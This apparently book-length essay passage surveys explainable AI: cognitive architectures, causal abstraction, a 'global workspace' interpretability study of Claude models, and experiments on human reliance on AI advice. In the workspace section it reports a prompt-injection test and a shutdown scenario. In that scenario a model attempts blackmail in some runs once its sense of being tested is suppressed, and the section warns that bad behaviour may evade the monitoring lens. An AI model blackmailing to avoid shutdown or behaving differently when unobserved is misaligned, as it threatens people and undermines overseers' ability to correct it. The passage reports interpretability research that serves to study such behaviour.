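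The opposing view is that people need reasons they can check even more as models improve, because they will rely on the answers more. Experiments by Du and colleagues give this some support. When they switched on the smallest model's longer reasoning mode, the share of responses in which the correct answer was more likely than not from the first step rose from 24 to 61 per cent. Moving to a larger model raised it from 25 to 39 per cent. In such responses, readers learn less from the written steps about where the answer came from, although the answer is more often right.

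A solver also reduces how much text a person has to check. The chains of thought in that study could run to more than a thousand steps. A person using a solver checks one formula for each sentence of the problem, and the solver does the derivation. This advantage disappears if nobody reads the formulas, or if only another language model does.

A solver is therefore easiest to justify where the same rules apply to many people. A bank could have a language model translate its lending rules into formulas, have an expert check them once, and use the approved formulas for every customer. Only the facts about each applicant would then need to be translated, and the applicant is often the person best able to spot a mistake in those facts.

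## Can theories of how minds work explain what an AI system is doing?

An expert can approve a bank's formulas without knowing how a language model produced them. But nobody can approve every move a robot makes or every sentence a chatbot writes, so people also need some account of how the system works. Psychologists have a similar problem with people, and explain behaviour in terms of beliefs, goals, memory and steps of reasoning. Some engineers build AI systems out of such parts so that explanations can refer to them. Other researchers test whether a psychological theory describes what happens inside an existing neural network. Both approaches apply the theory to the machine, whereas CoXAM simulated the person reading an explanation.

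### Goals, beliefs and lost keys

A cognitive architecture is a fixed scheme of memory, goals and decision steps, which a designer fills with knowledge about a task. A typical program built this way updates its memory with what it perceives, picks a goal, finds a plan whose preconditions hold, carries out the next step and starts again. Learned components can perform some functions, such as recognising objects. The program stores its goals and beliefs as explicit entries in memory, so it can display the ones that led to an action.

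*Explaining Explaining* (Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, 2024) argues that critical applications need systems that use explicit knowledge for anything that involves reasoning, and learned components only where nobody needs an explanation, such as for a robot's balance. It says that systems based on machine learning are usually black boxes, and that explainable AI avoids this problem by redefining "explanation" to include reasons computed afterwards, which may not be the real ones. It also argues that researchers who study users' needs can't meet those needs while committed to machine learning.

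This is a good argument against many post-hoc explanations of neural networks, but it is too broad as a claim about machine learning. Inductive logic programming (ILP) systems also learn from data, and people can read the rules they learn.

The team's own systems are called LEIAs, short for language-endowed intelligent agents. In a demonstration, a man named Danny asks two simulated robots, a ground vehicle and a drone, to find the keys he has lost in his apartment:

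1. The ground vehicle, which leads the team, translates the request into a formal language in which every concept has one meaning.
2. It puts a joint search on its agenda and checks the plan's preconditions. It has to know what the object is, what it looks like and where Danny last saw it.
3. It knows only that the object is a set of keys, so it asks Danny about the other two.
4. It proposes a search to the drone, which agrees. They report to each other after searching each zone.
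5. When the vehicle finds the keys, it describes their position to the drone by compass direction ("north of the couch") and to Danny in everyday terms ("behind the couch").

Panels on the screen show the agenda, the interpretation of each sentence and an English version of the reasoning. If Danny wonders why the vehicle asked what his keys look like, he can see which precondition it had not met. MYCIN could also answer such questions, but it didn't adapt its wording to the listener.

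The panels leave out the learned components, including the ones that steer the robots within a zone. If the vision component mistook a bottle opener for the keys, the panels would correctly show that the vehicle believed it had found the keys, but not why. Nirenburg and colleagues report only a demonstration, and didn't test whether people who saw the panels could predict the robots' behaviour or notice their mistakes. They suggest that such panels could be an alternative to benchmarks for evaluating AI, but a panel that shows the system has a reason doesn't show whether a user understands it.

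### Fast answers and slow ones

Psychologists often distinguish quick, effortless judgements from slow, deliberate reasoning, a division Daniel Kahneman made famous. Some AI designs copy it. A fast component, which has usually learned from past cases, proposes an answer and a confidence level. A controller then accepts the answer or calls a slow component, such as a planner or a logic solver.

Suppose the fast component takes 0.1 seconds, the slow one takes 5 seconds, and the controller calls the slow one for the least certain fifth of cases. The average time is 0.1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.1 seconds. If the fast component is right in 95 per cent of the cases it handles alone and the slow one in 99 per cent of the rest, the system is right about 96 per cent of the time. But only one answer in five comes with a derivation. The slow component could also write reasons for the other answers, though these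 would be post-hoc explanations.

Francesca Rossi and colleagues tested a design of this kind, SOFAI, on agents navigating a simulated grid. They reported that the combination made better decisions, used computing time more efficiently, and relied less on the slow component as it gained experience. These results concern performance and don't show whether anyone understood the agent. They also suggest a problem for explanation, because there would be less deliberation to show once an agent had experience.

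### Marr's levels and the missing middle

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in his 1982 book *Vision* that a full account of an information-processing system covers three levels: the problem the system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. A shop till, for instance, adds up prices to find what a customer owes. It might add decimal digits column by column, using toothed wheels or electronic circuits.

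SHAP scores, AXps and counterfactuals describe how a model's output depends on its input, so they mostly concern the problem the model solves. A table of weights is closer to the physical level. Neither kind of description gives the algorithm the model uses to solve the problem.

The algorithm matters because two systems can give the same answers on every test and still work differently. One program might add two-digit numbers by looking up the answer in a table of all 8,100 pairs, while another adds them column by column. Both would give the same answers for two-digit numbers, but only the second could add three-digit numbers.

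In his talk *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, Zednik argues that cognitive science explains natural intelligence with cognitive models, and that explainable AI falls short by the same standard because it mostly lacks them. He thinks explainable AI needs such models to promote fairness, robustness and high performance. The case for robustness is convincing, since anyone who knew that a program used a lookup table could predict where it would fail. A refused loan applicant may not need as much. If £5,000 more income would have brought approval, it is useful for her to know that, whatever algorithm made the decision.

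A cognitive model of a network also has to match what the network does internally. Otherwise it may only be a plausible story, like the causal diagram used to give strategic reasons for the StarCraft agent's moves.

### Swapping a number inside a network

Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a system's internal workings match a symbolic algorithm. Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2021. A researcher writes the algorithm, proposes which part of the network holds each of its variables, and changes those parts to see whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm.

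Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. The hypothesis is that it first computes *s* = *a* + *b* and then *s* + *c*, and that a particular group of neurons holds *s*. The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3. It answers 6, and according to the hypothesis *s* is 3.
2. Run it on 4, 5 and 1. It answers 10, and *s* should be 9. Record the activity of the chosen neurons.
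3. Run it on 1, 2 and 3 again, but replace the activity of those neurons with the recorded activity.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, 9 + 3 = 12.

The number 12 is not the right answer to either original sum, so the network is unlikely to produce it by accident. Under a rival hypothesis, the network adds *b* and *c* first, and these neurons hold their sum. The swap would then replace 5 with 6, and the network would answer 1 + 6 = 7. Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report how often the prediction is right.

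This is better evidence than a formula that can read *s* from the neurons, because a network may contain information that it doesn't use. But the swap would also produce 12 if the neurons held 4 and 5 separately and a later layer added them. Researchers can check for this by comparing the neurons' activity for 4 + 5 and 2 + 7, which should be the same if the neurons hold only the sum. The method of locating *s* also has to be simple, because a complicated method could do the addition itself, and the result would then reveal little about the network.

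### A workspace of unspoken words

One recent attempt to find the parts of a psychological theory inside a network uses global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work in parallel outside awareness, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace they all share. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates this with a reader who can describe her plan to go shopping but doesn't notice her brain adjusting her posture.

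Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. They asked whether some internal states are available for reports and flexible reasoning while the rest are not. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, *h*, which every layer updates. The last layer's list determines the score of each possible next token. The researchers measured how a tiny change to *h* in a middle layer affects the last layer's list, for the same token and later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts. The average is a table of numbers, *J*. Leaving out a rescaling step, the scores are

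scores = *W* × *J* × *h*

where *W* is the table that the model itself uses to turn its final list into scores. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the model is inclined to produce now or later. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens.

The averaging removes effects that depend on one particular text. If a change raises the score for "spider" by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in three texts, its average effect is 0.2. If it raises the score by 0.6 in one text and lowers it by 0.3 in each of the other two, the average is zero.

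Each token also has a direction, meaning a pattern of changes to *h* that raises the token's score. Combinations of a few of these directions, usually up to 25, make up what the researchers call the J-space. The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's internal activity.

One of their tests used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in *h*. For example, if *h* contains five units of "spider" and one of "ant", the swap leaves one of "spider" and five of "ant" and changes nothing else. The swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

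Across 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model used the middle step to find the answer, and that the swap didn't work only because the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8".

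The researchers also found each middle step's representation by a method that didn't use the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. They swapped each part separately on 90 questions:

| What the researchers swapped | Predicted answer came first |
|---|---|
| The part inside the J-space (about 10–15% of the variation) | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

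Most of the representation lay outside the J-space, but the small part inside it accounted for most of its effect on the model's output. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers, the same order in which a person would compute them.

Global workspace theory also implies that many processes can use the same information. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across a larger set of countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps produced the predicted answer, and doubling the strength of the swap raised that to 101. Number swaps failed especially often. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or its representation of them doesn't match the tokens.

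Not every task depends on the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In a broader test, they removed the ten strongest J-space directions for each token. Doing this over the widest range of layers reduced accuracy to near zero on questions with a middle step, but hardly affected it on sentiment judgements or multiple-choice exam questions.

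### Reading the workspace as an explanation

The lens provides a short list of words that the model may never write. In one safety test, Opus 4.5 received invented search results about Anthropic and ignored them in its reply. As the model processed the results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had classified them as an attempt to manipulate it.

In another test, an AI assistant is given information that an executive plans to shut it down, along with material it could use for blackmail. In 71 per cent of runs, Sonnet 4.5's reasoning described the situation as a test, and the model never attempted blackmail. When the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", its reasoning mentioned a test in 3 per cent of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

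In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), one of three commentaries that Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda suggests a simpler reading, that removing those directions may mainly stop the model from writing the words, and what it has already written affects what it does next. He still expects some real effect. He considers the lens more useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model's behaviour than for confirming them.

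A list of words such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" is also an incomplete explanation, because it doesn't show how the model connects them. The lens can show a concept that needs several tokens only in parts, and Gurnee and colleagues couldn't interpret some lists. They also warn that well-practised bad behaviour might bypass the J-space, so an innocent-looking list wouldn't prove that a model is safe.

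### Is it really a workspace?

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the brain version of the theory, see many parallels with the human workspace but also important differences. In the brain, loops of activity keep information in the workspace, whereas a language model passes information through its layers in one direction and can loop only by reading its own output.

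In people, information also enters the workspace suddenly, an effect called ignition. The neuroscientists noted that the first draft hadn't shown this in the model. Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model blends of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the internal activity changed gradually with the blend. From about 38 per cent of the way through the network, it was close to the pattern for one country or the other and switched sharply between them. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as progress but still say that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

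Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues distinguish a set of specially accessible representations from a workspace that connects them. They think there is strong evidence for the representations, but that these might become accessible through separate mechanisms. The lens picks out directions with large effects on later output, so it is less surprising that many parts of the network respond to them. The study also doesn't show that the rest of the network consists of specialised modules for a workspace to connect.

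Nanda's team tried to repeat the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. Nanda says the core claims held up, but the individual results were mixed. Swaps worked across languages, while the poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because the model was weaker or the team made a mistake. On questions with a middle step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the step. Nanda thinks the questions were too easy and used pairs, such as France and Paris, that the model may represent in similar ways. If so, this test can't show that Qwen worked out the country before the capital.

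A harsher critique, *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, calls the J-space an "unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness". That objection may be fair if the J-space is used to measure consciousness, but the claims about reasoning are testable. For example, replacing "spider" with "ant" could have left the answer at 8, which would have counted against them.

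The division between flexible and automatic tasks is harder to test. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that "automatic" could simply mean "doesn't need the J-space", and admit they can't predict which tasks will need it. Removing the strongest J-space directions barely affected performance on exam questions, which many people would expect to take deliberate thought. If researchers can classify a task only after running the experiment, the theory hasn't yet explained the result.

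### Psychology experiments on language models

Researchers can also test language models the way psychologists test people, by studying their answers. In 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz did this with GPT-3, a language model from 2020, using classic experiments on decisions, the search for information and causal reasoning. GPT-3 did about as well as people or better on several problems presented as short stories. But small changes to the stories could cause serious errors, and it failed a test of causal reasoning. These failures are no longer a good guide to what current models can do. Human-like answers to famous problems are still hard to interpret, because a model may have learned from texts that discuss those problems.

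An AI system can behave like a person without working in a similar way. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier research on a language model whose description of how it added numbers had little to do with how it got the result. Someone who saw only its correct answers and its description might conclude that it added as people do.

The same caution applies to internal measurements. People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of it more. Gurnee and colleagues told models to ignore a concept while copying an unrelated sentence. The concept appeared in the lens more often than when the instructions didn't mention it, but less often than when the models were told to concentrate on it. This resembles the white bear effect, but merely mentioning a concept could bring it up almost as strongly as telling the models to concentrate on it, so they may have been reacting to the word rather than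 failing to suppress a thought.

Changing the internal state can distinguish some of these possibilities. At the neuroscientists' suggestion, the researchers adapted an experiment on conscious control. The model read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and was then told to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the early workspace layers barely affected the model's ability to name France when asked to, but made it name France about five times as often when told to name a different country. Removing the direction from late layers made "France" less likely under both instructions.

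The model therefore seems to need an early representation of France to avoid saying it. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to the way the prefrontal cortex suppresses a habitual response. The experiment supports a similarity in function, but it doesn't show that the model and the brain suppress responses in the same way. A developer who wants to know why a model keeps mentioning something it was told to avoid may not need that comparison, because the experiment already indicates which layers to examine.

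## Do these explanations improve the decisions people make with AI?

A loan officer may have only a minute to decide whether to follow an AI's advice, while a developer can spend days working out which layers of a network produce an unwanted word. A good explanation should help the loan officer follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Being able to predict the model's output isn't enough for this.

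Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) uses the terms "detrimental adherence" and "detrimental override", and measures each only on the cases where it can happen. Suppose an AI advises an officer to approve or refuse 100 applicants and is right about 70 of them:

| | Advice alone | Advice with an explanation |
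|---|---|---|
| Right advice she follows (of 70) | 56 | 60 |
| Wrong advice she follows (of 30) | 12 | 16 |
| Cases where she agrees with the AI | 68 | 76 |
| Correct decisions | 74 | 74 |

The explanation makes her agree with the AI more often, but her decisions are no better, because she gains four correct decisions by accepting more right advice and loses four by accepting more wrong advice. A company that measured only agreement would think the explanation had improved her decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an exploratory analysis. Explanations made people rely on the AI more, mostly when its prediction was wrong, and their accuracy hardly changed.

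### Explained advice and bare advice

The most direct evidence comes from a meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), which pooled results on classification tasks from 27 articles. Across 7,706 participants, people given AI advice with explanations were more accurate than people given advice alone, by 0.09 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with explanations did better than about 54 per cent of the people given advice alone, where 50 per cent would mean no effect.

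A separate comparison between people given AI advice with explanations and people given no AI advice showed a much larger effect of 0.52. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the AI's prediction rather than its explanation.

Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag graded the studies for risk of bias, such as unclear random assignment or excluding participants afterwards. The effect was 0.28 in the high-risk studies and 0.05 in the low-risk ones, and the latter was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.38). The type of explanation made no significant difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. It isn't very surprising that counterfactuals didn't help, because they show an applicant what would have changed the model's answer, which doesn't show an officer whether the answer is right.

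Haag concludes that the effect of explanations depends heavily on circumstances. But when Haag removed the five most unusual of the 68 results, the average effect stayed at about 0.10 and most of the variation between studies disappeared. This suggests that explanations usually add little, rather than helping a lot in some settings and harming in others. It isn't conclusive, because removing outliers always makes the remaining results more alike.

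Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) think most experiments give people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, they reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, using a stricter comparison. A positive score means people with AI did better than either the people or the AI alone.

| Studies with explanations | Results | Average effect | 95% credible interval |
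|---|---|---|---|
| Participants did not learn the correct answers | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Participants learned the correct answer after each case | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

People given AI advice without explanations may also do worse than the AI alone, so the first row doesn't show that explanations did harm. The second row is promising but uncertain, because its interval includes zero. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Feedback is also hard to provide in lending, because a borrower may take years to default and the bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

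*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a small study in which participants answered difficult questions, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. They were right 37.0 per cent of the time on their own, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after the explanation, although their confidence had risen. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time, so they would probably have done much better by always copying it.

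### Committing to an answer first

People may over-rely on AI partly because seeing an answer immediately gives them less reason to think for themselves. Cognitive forcing functions are meant to prevent this by making people think before they get the advice. A program can require users to give their own answer first, make them wait, or show advice only when they ask for it.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that such designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations alone, but also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they liked and trusted it. According to a later summary by Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, the designs did not improve overall performance compared with ordinary explanations. This can happen if people reject more right advice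 as well as more wrong advice, which is the reverse of the pattern in the loan table.

People sometimes switch to an AI's wrong answer even after choosing their own. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong and differed from their choice, people with experience of AI who saw written explanations switched to it 36.9 per cent of the time, a lower rate than with the other kinds of explanation. Because everyone answered first, the study can't show whether doing so helped.

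Asking people to reflect may work better than just making them answer early. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which explanations with guided reflection reduced overreliance and made diabetes predictions more accurate.

### Evidence for and against every option

Miller, whose survey encouraged AI researchers to study how people explain things, later criticised the usual practice of recommending an answer and then defending it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he proposed "evaluative AI", which need not recommend anything. It helps people rule out unlikely options and shows them evidence for and against any remaining option they want to examine. A doctor looking at a skin lesion might compare the evidence for melanoma with the evidence for a less dangerous condition, instead of receiving one diagnosis and reasons to believe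 it.

One way to calculate the evidence is

weight of evidence = ln(*P*(*x* | *h*) ÷ *P*(*x* | not *h*))

where *x* is a feature and *h* is an option. Suppose 60 per cent of cheap houses are old, compared with 20 per cent of other houses. A house's age then counts ln 3 = 1.1 in favour of "cheap". If 10 per cent of cheap houses have a fireplace and 40 per cent of others do, a fireplace counts ln 0.25 = −1.4, which is evidence against "cheap". The weights can be added if the features are independent within each group.

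Le and colleagues (2024), in *From Evidence to Decision*, tested this with 302 people, who judged whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence but not the answer. A third saw evidence on all three price levels but no answer. Participants also gave probabilities, which the researchers graded with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between a probability and the actual outcome, so lower scores are better.

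| | AI's answer and evidence | Evidence only, answer hidden | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Showing evidence on all three prices gave the best Brier score and took no longer. But the researchers chose houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them, which favours any design that makes people disagree with the AI. Compared with a recommendation, showing all the evidence reduced agreement by about 21 percentage points when the AI was wrong and by about 7 when it was right. At those rates, a recommendation would lead to more correct answers if the AI were right more than about 76 per cent of the time. The threshold is probably lower, because someone who rejects the AI's wrong price can still choose another wrong one.

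The evidence can also be misleading. In a second experiment, the evidence about one house favoured a medium price and counted strongly against a high one, although the true price was high. Every participant who saw the evidence on all three prices chose medium.

Kornowicz found no benefit in a preregistered experiment with 375 participants. Each participant estimated how likely it was that each of four people earned more than the median income, using 20 facts such as age and education. The evidence came from SHAP scores, shown in charts with a written version below.

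| What participants saw | Average Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The last group was closest to Miller's proposal and had the worst average score, but the differences between groups could be due to chance (p = 0.154). Only 63 per cent of that group opened the evidence every time. Each participant made four estimates, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction. Its AI was right about 15 of the 20 people in the sample. By Le's figures, neither design should have an advantage at an accuracy close to that, so the two results may be compatible.

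Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked at how much evidence people need before they say yes. Their 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time. The researchers calculated two numbers from the hit rate *H*, the share of real themes that people accepted, and the false alarm rate *F*, the share of false themes they accepted:

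sensitivity *d′* = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)
criterion *c* = −0.5 × (Z(*H*) + Z(*F*))

Z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Suppose one person accepts 69 per cent of real themes and 7 per cent of false ones, and another accepts 84 per cent and 16 per cent respectively. Both have a sensitivity of about 2, so they are equally good at telling real themes from false ones. But the first person's criterion is about 0.5 and the second's is about 0, because the second accepts a theme on weaker evidence.

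Accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. Compared with having no AI, a recommendation lowered the criterion by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation had no significant effect on the criterion, but people who received it took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who received only a recommendation.

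Benk and Miller call the lower criterion a "hidden bias". It would be dangerous in their example of a forensic analyst identifying suspects, where a false alarm could mean accusing an innocent person. But their participants started out very cautious, with a criterion of 1.16, so the recommendations moved them closer to the neutral value of 0. Whether this shift is harmful depends on how much worse a false alarm is than a miss.

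### Who benefits?

Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that force people to think mostly benefited those with a high "need for cognition", which psychologists measure by asking how much someone enjoys demanding thought. A bank that introduced such a design might therefore help the staff who are most inclined to accept advice without thinking the least.

Professional knowledge seems to offer some protection against wrong AI advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors followed wrong AI labels on teaching questions 66 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for people recruited online. When both groups saw the AI's written reasoning without highlighting, the difference was no longer significant. Benk and Miller say that expertise gave no protection in their study, but they tested members of the public with varying knowledge of such puzzles, not professionals. They report that knowledge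 did not affect the criterion overall, but this doesn't show whether recommendations shifted it equally for everyone.

Experience with AI also mattered when people had already chosen an answer. When the AI was right and they were wrong, written explanations persuaded 76.7 per cent of people without AI experience to switch, compared with 51.1 per cent of those with it.

People also disagree about which explanations are good. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, had people rate six kinds of explanation in written scenarios, including a refused loan. Ratings varied with the person and the situation. Contrastive explanations were not generally the most popular or the easiest to understand, although Miller's survey had found that people ask contrastive questions. These ratings are opinions, so they don't show which explanations would improve people's decisions.

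### Sonographers, psychologists and physiotherapy videos

Haag notes that most of the experiments in the meta-analysis used post-hoc explanations. Its average therefore provides little evidence about models that are interpretable by design, or about systems that reason with rules and concepts.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested a model that estimates the age of a fetus from an image and explains the estimate by comparing the image with prototypes, much as ProtoPNet does for birds. Ten sonographers made estimates in a three-stage study of how the model affected their trust, reliance and performance. They differed on all three, and an average over only ten people can hide the fact that an explanation helps one sonographer and misleads another.

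*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) is closer to the hybrid systems that use concepts. It presents a tool that finds concepts in a picture of a skin lesion and calculates how strongly each one counts for or against several diagnoses. Kornowicz wrote in November 2024 that nobody had tested it with users. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) had five psychologists review recommendations from a system that shows supporting and contradicting research. They rated the usefulness of the contradictions 4.9 out of 5, but the study did not test whether they made better decisions.

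For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues spent 18 months with a team developing an AI that predicts cerebral palsy from three-minute videos of infants. Explanations of the model's inner workings did not satisfy the clinicians. They came to trust the system when a simple graph let them compare its predictions with their own assessments. This supports Miller's idea that experts want to test a judgement rather than receive a defence of it. But the study involved three clinicians and nine infants, and the clinicians saw each prediction only after deciding on treatment. So although the study took place in a real clinic, it didn't cover routine use and couldn't show whether the predictions improved care.

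Reviews of medical research are more favourable to explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counts 34 studies that measured decisions, of which 23 reported better diagnoses and four found no significant change. In one of these studies, accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent with example-based explanations. In another, it rose from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent with AI assistance that included explanations, but some or all of that gain may have come from the AI's predictions. Counting positive studies also gives a large, careful trial the same weight as a small one.

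Individual studies that compare explained with unexplained advice provide better evidence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes one in which explanations helped clinicians accept right recommendations and reject wrong ones. A review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found mixed effects across studies. Explanations often increased trust in accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, but sometimes led clinicians to accept wrong advice. The review's firmer finding was that clinicians made substantially worse decisions when the AI was wrong.

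### Debugging, audit and appeal

Most of these experiments measure decisions on individual cases, so defenders of explainable AI can reply that explanations have other purposes. Martens and colleagues list five, including finding faulty reasoning and improving the model. One good explanation may be enough for a developer to find a fault that affects thousands of people, even if explanations would not help a loan officer assess any particular applicant.

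Learned rules offer some evidence that these explanations improve decisions. Anyone who knows poker could spot the mistake in the learned rule for "one pair" just by reading it. Finzel describes a similar use in pathology, where experts can check learned rules about how deeply a tumour has spread against established medical classifications. A mismatch could mean that the model has learned something false or that the classification is incomplete.

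Explanations used for appeals need a different measure. The Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract wanted to know whether the firm had used her data correctly. An explanation that let her correct one false record would have been useful even if it didn't improve the average accuracy of credit decisions. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to count how many wrongly refused applicants get the decision reversed and how many rightly refused applicants waste time on hopeless appeals.

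A convincing explanation can mislead auditors and developers as well as loan officers. Researchers could test this by planting known faults in several models and giving some auditors explanations and others only the models' outputs. They could then compare how many faults each group finds and how many false alarms it raises.
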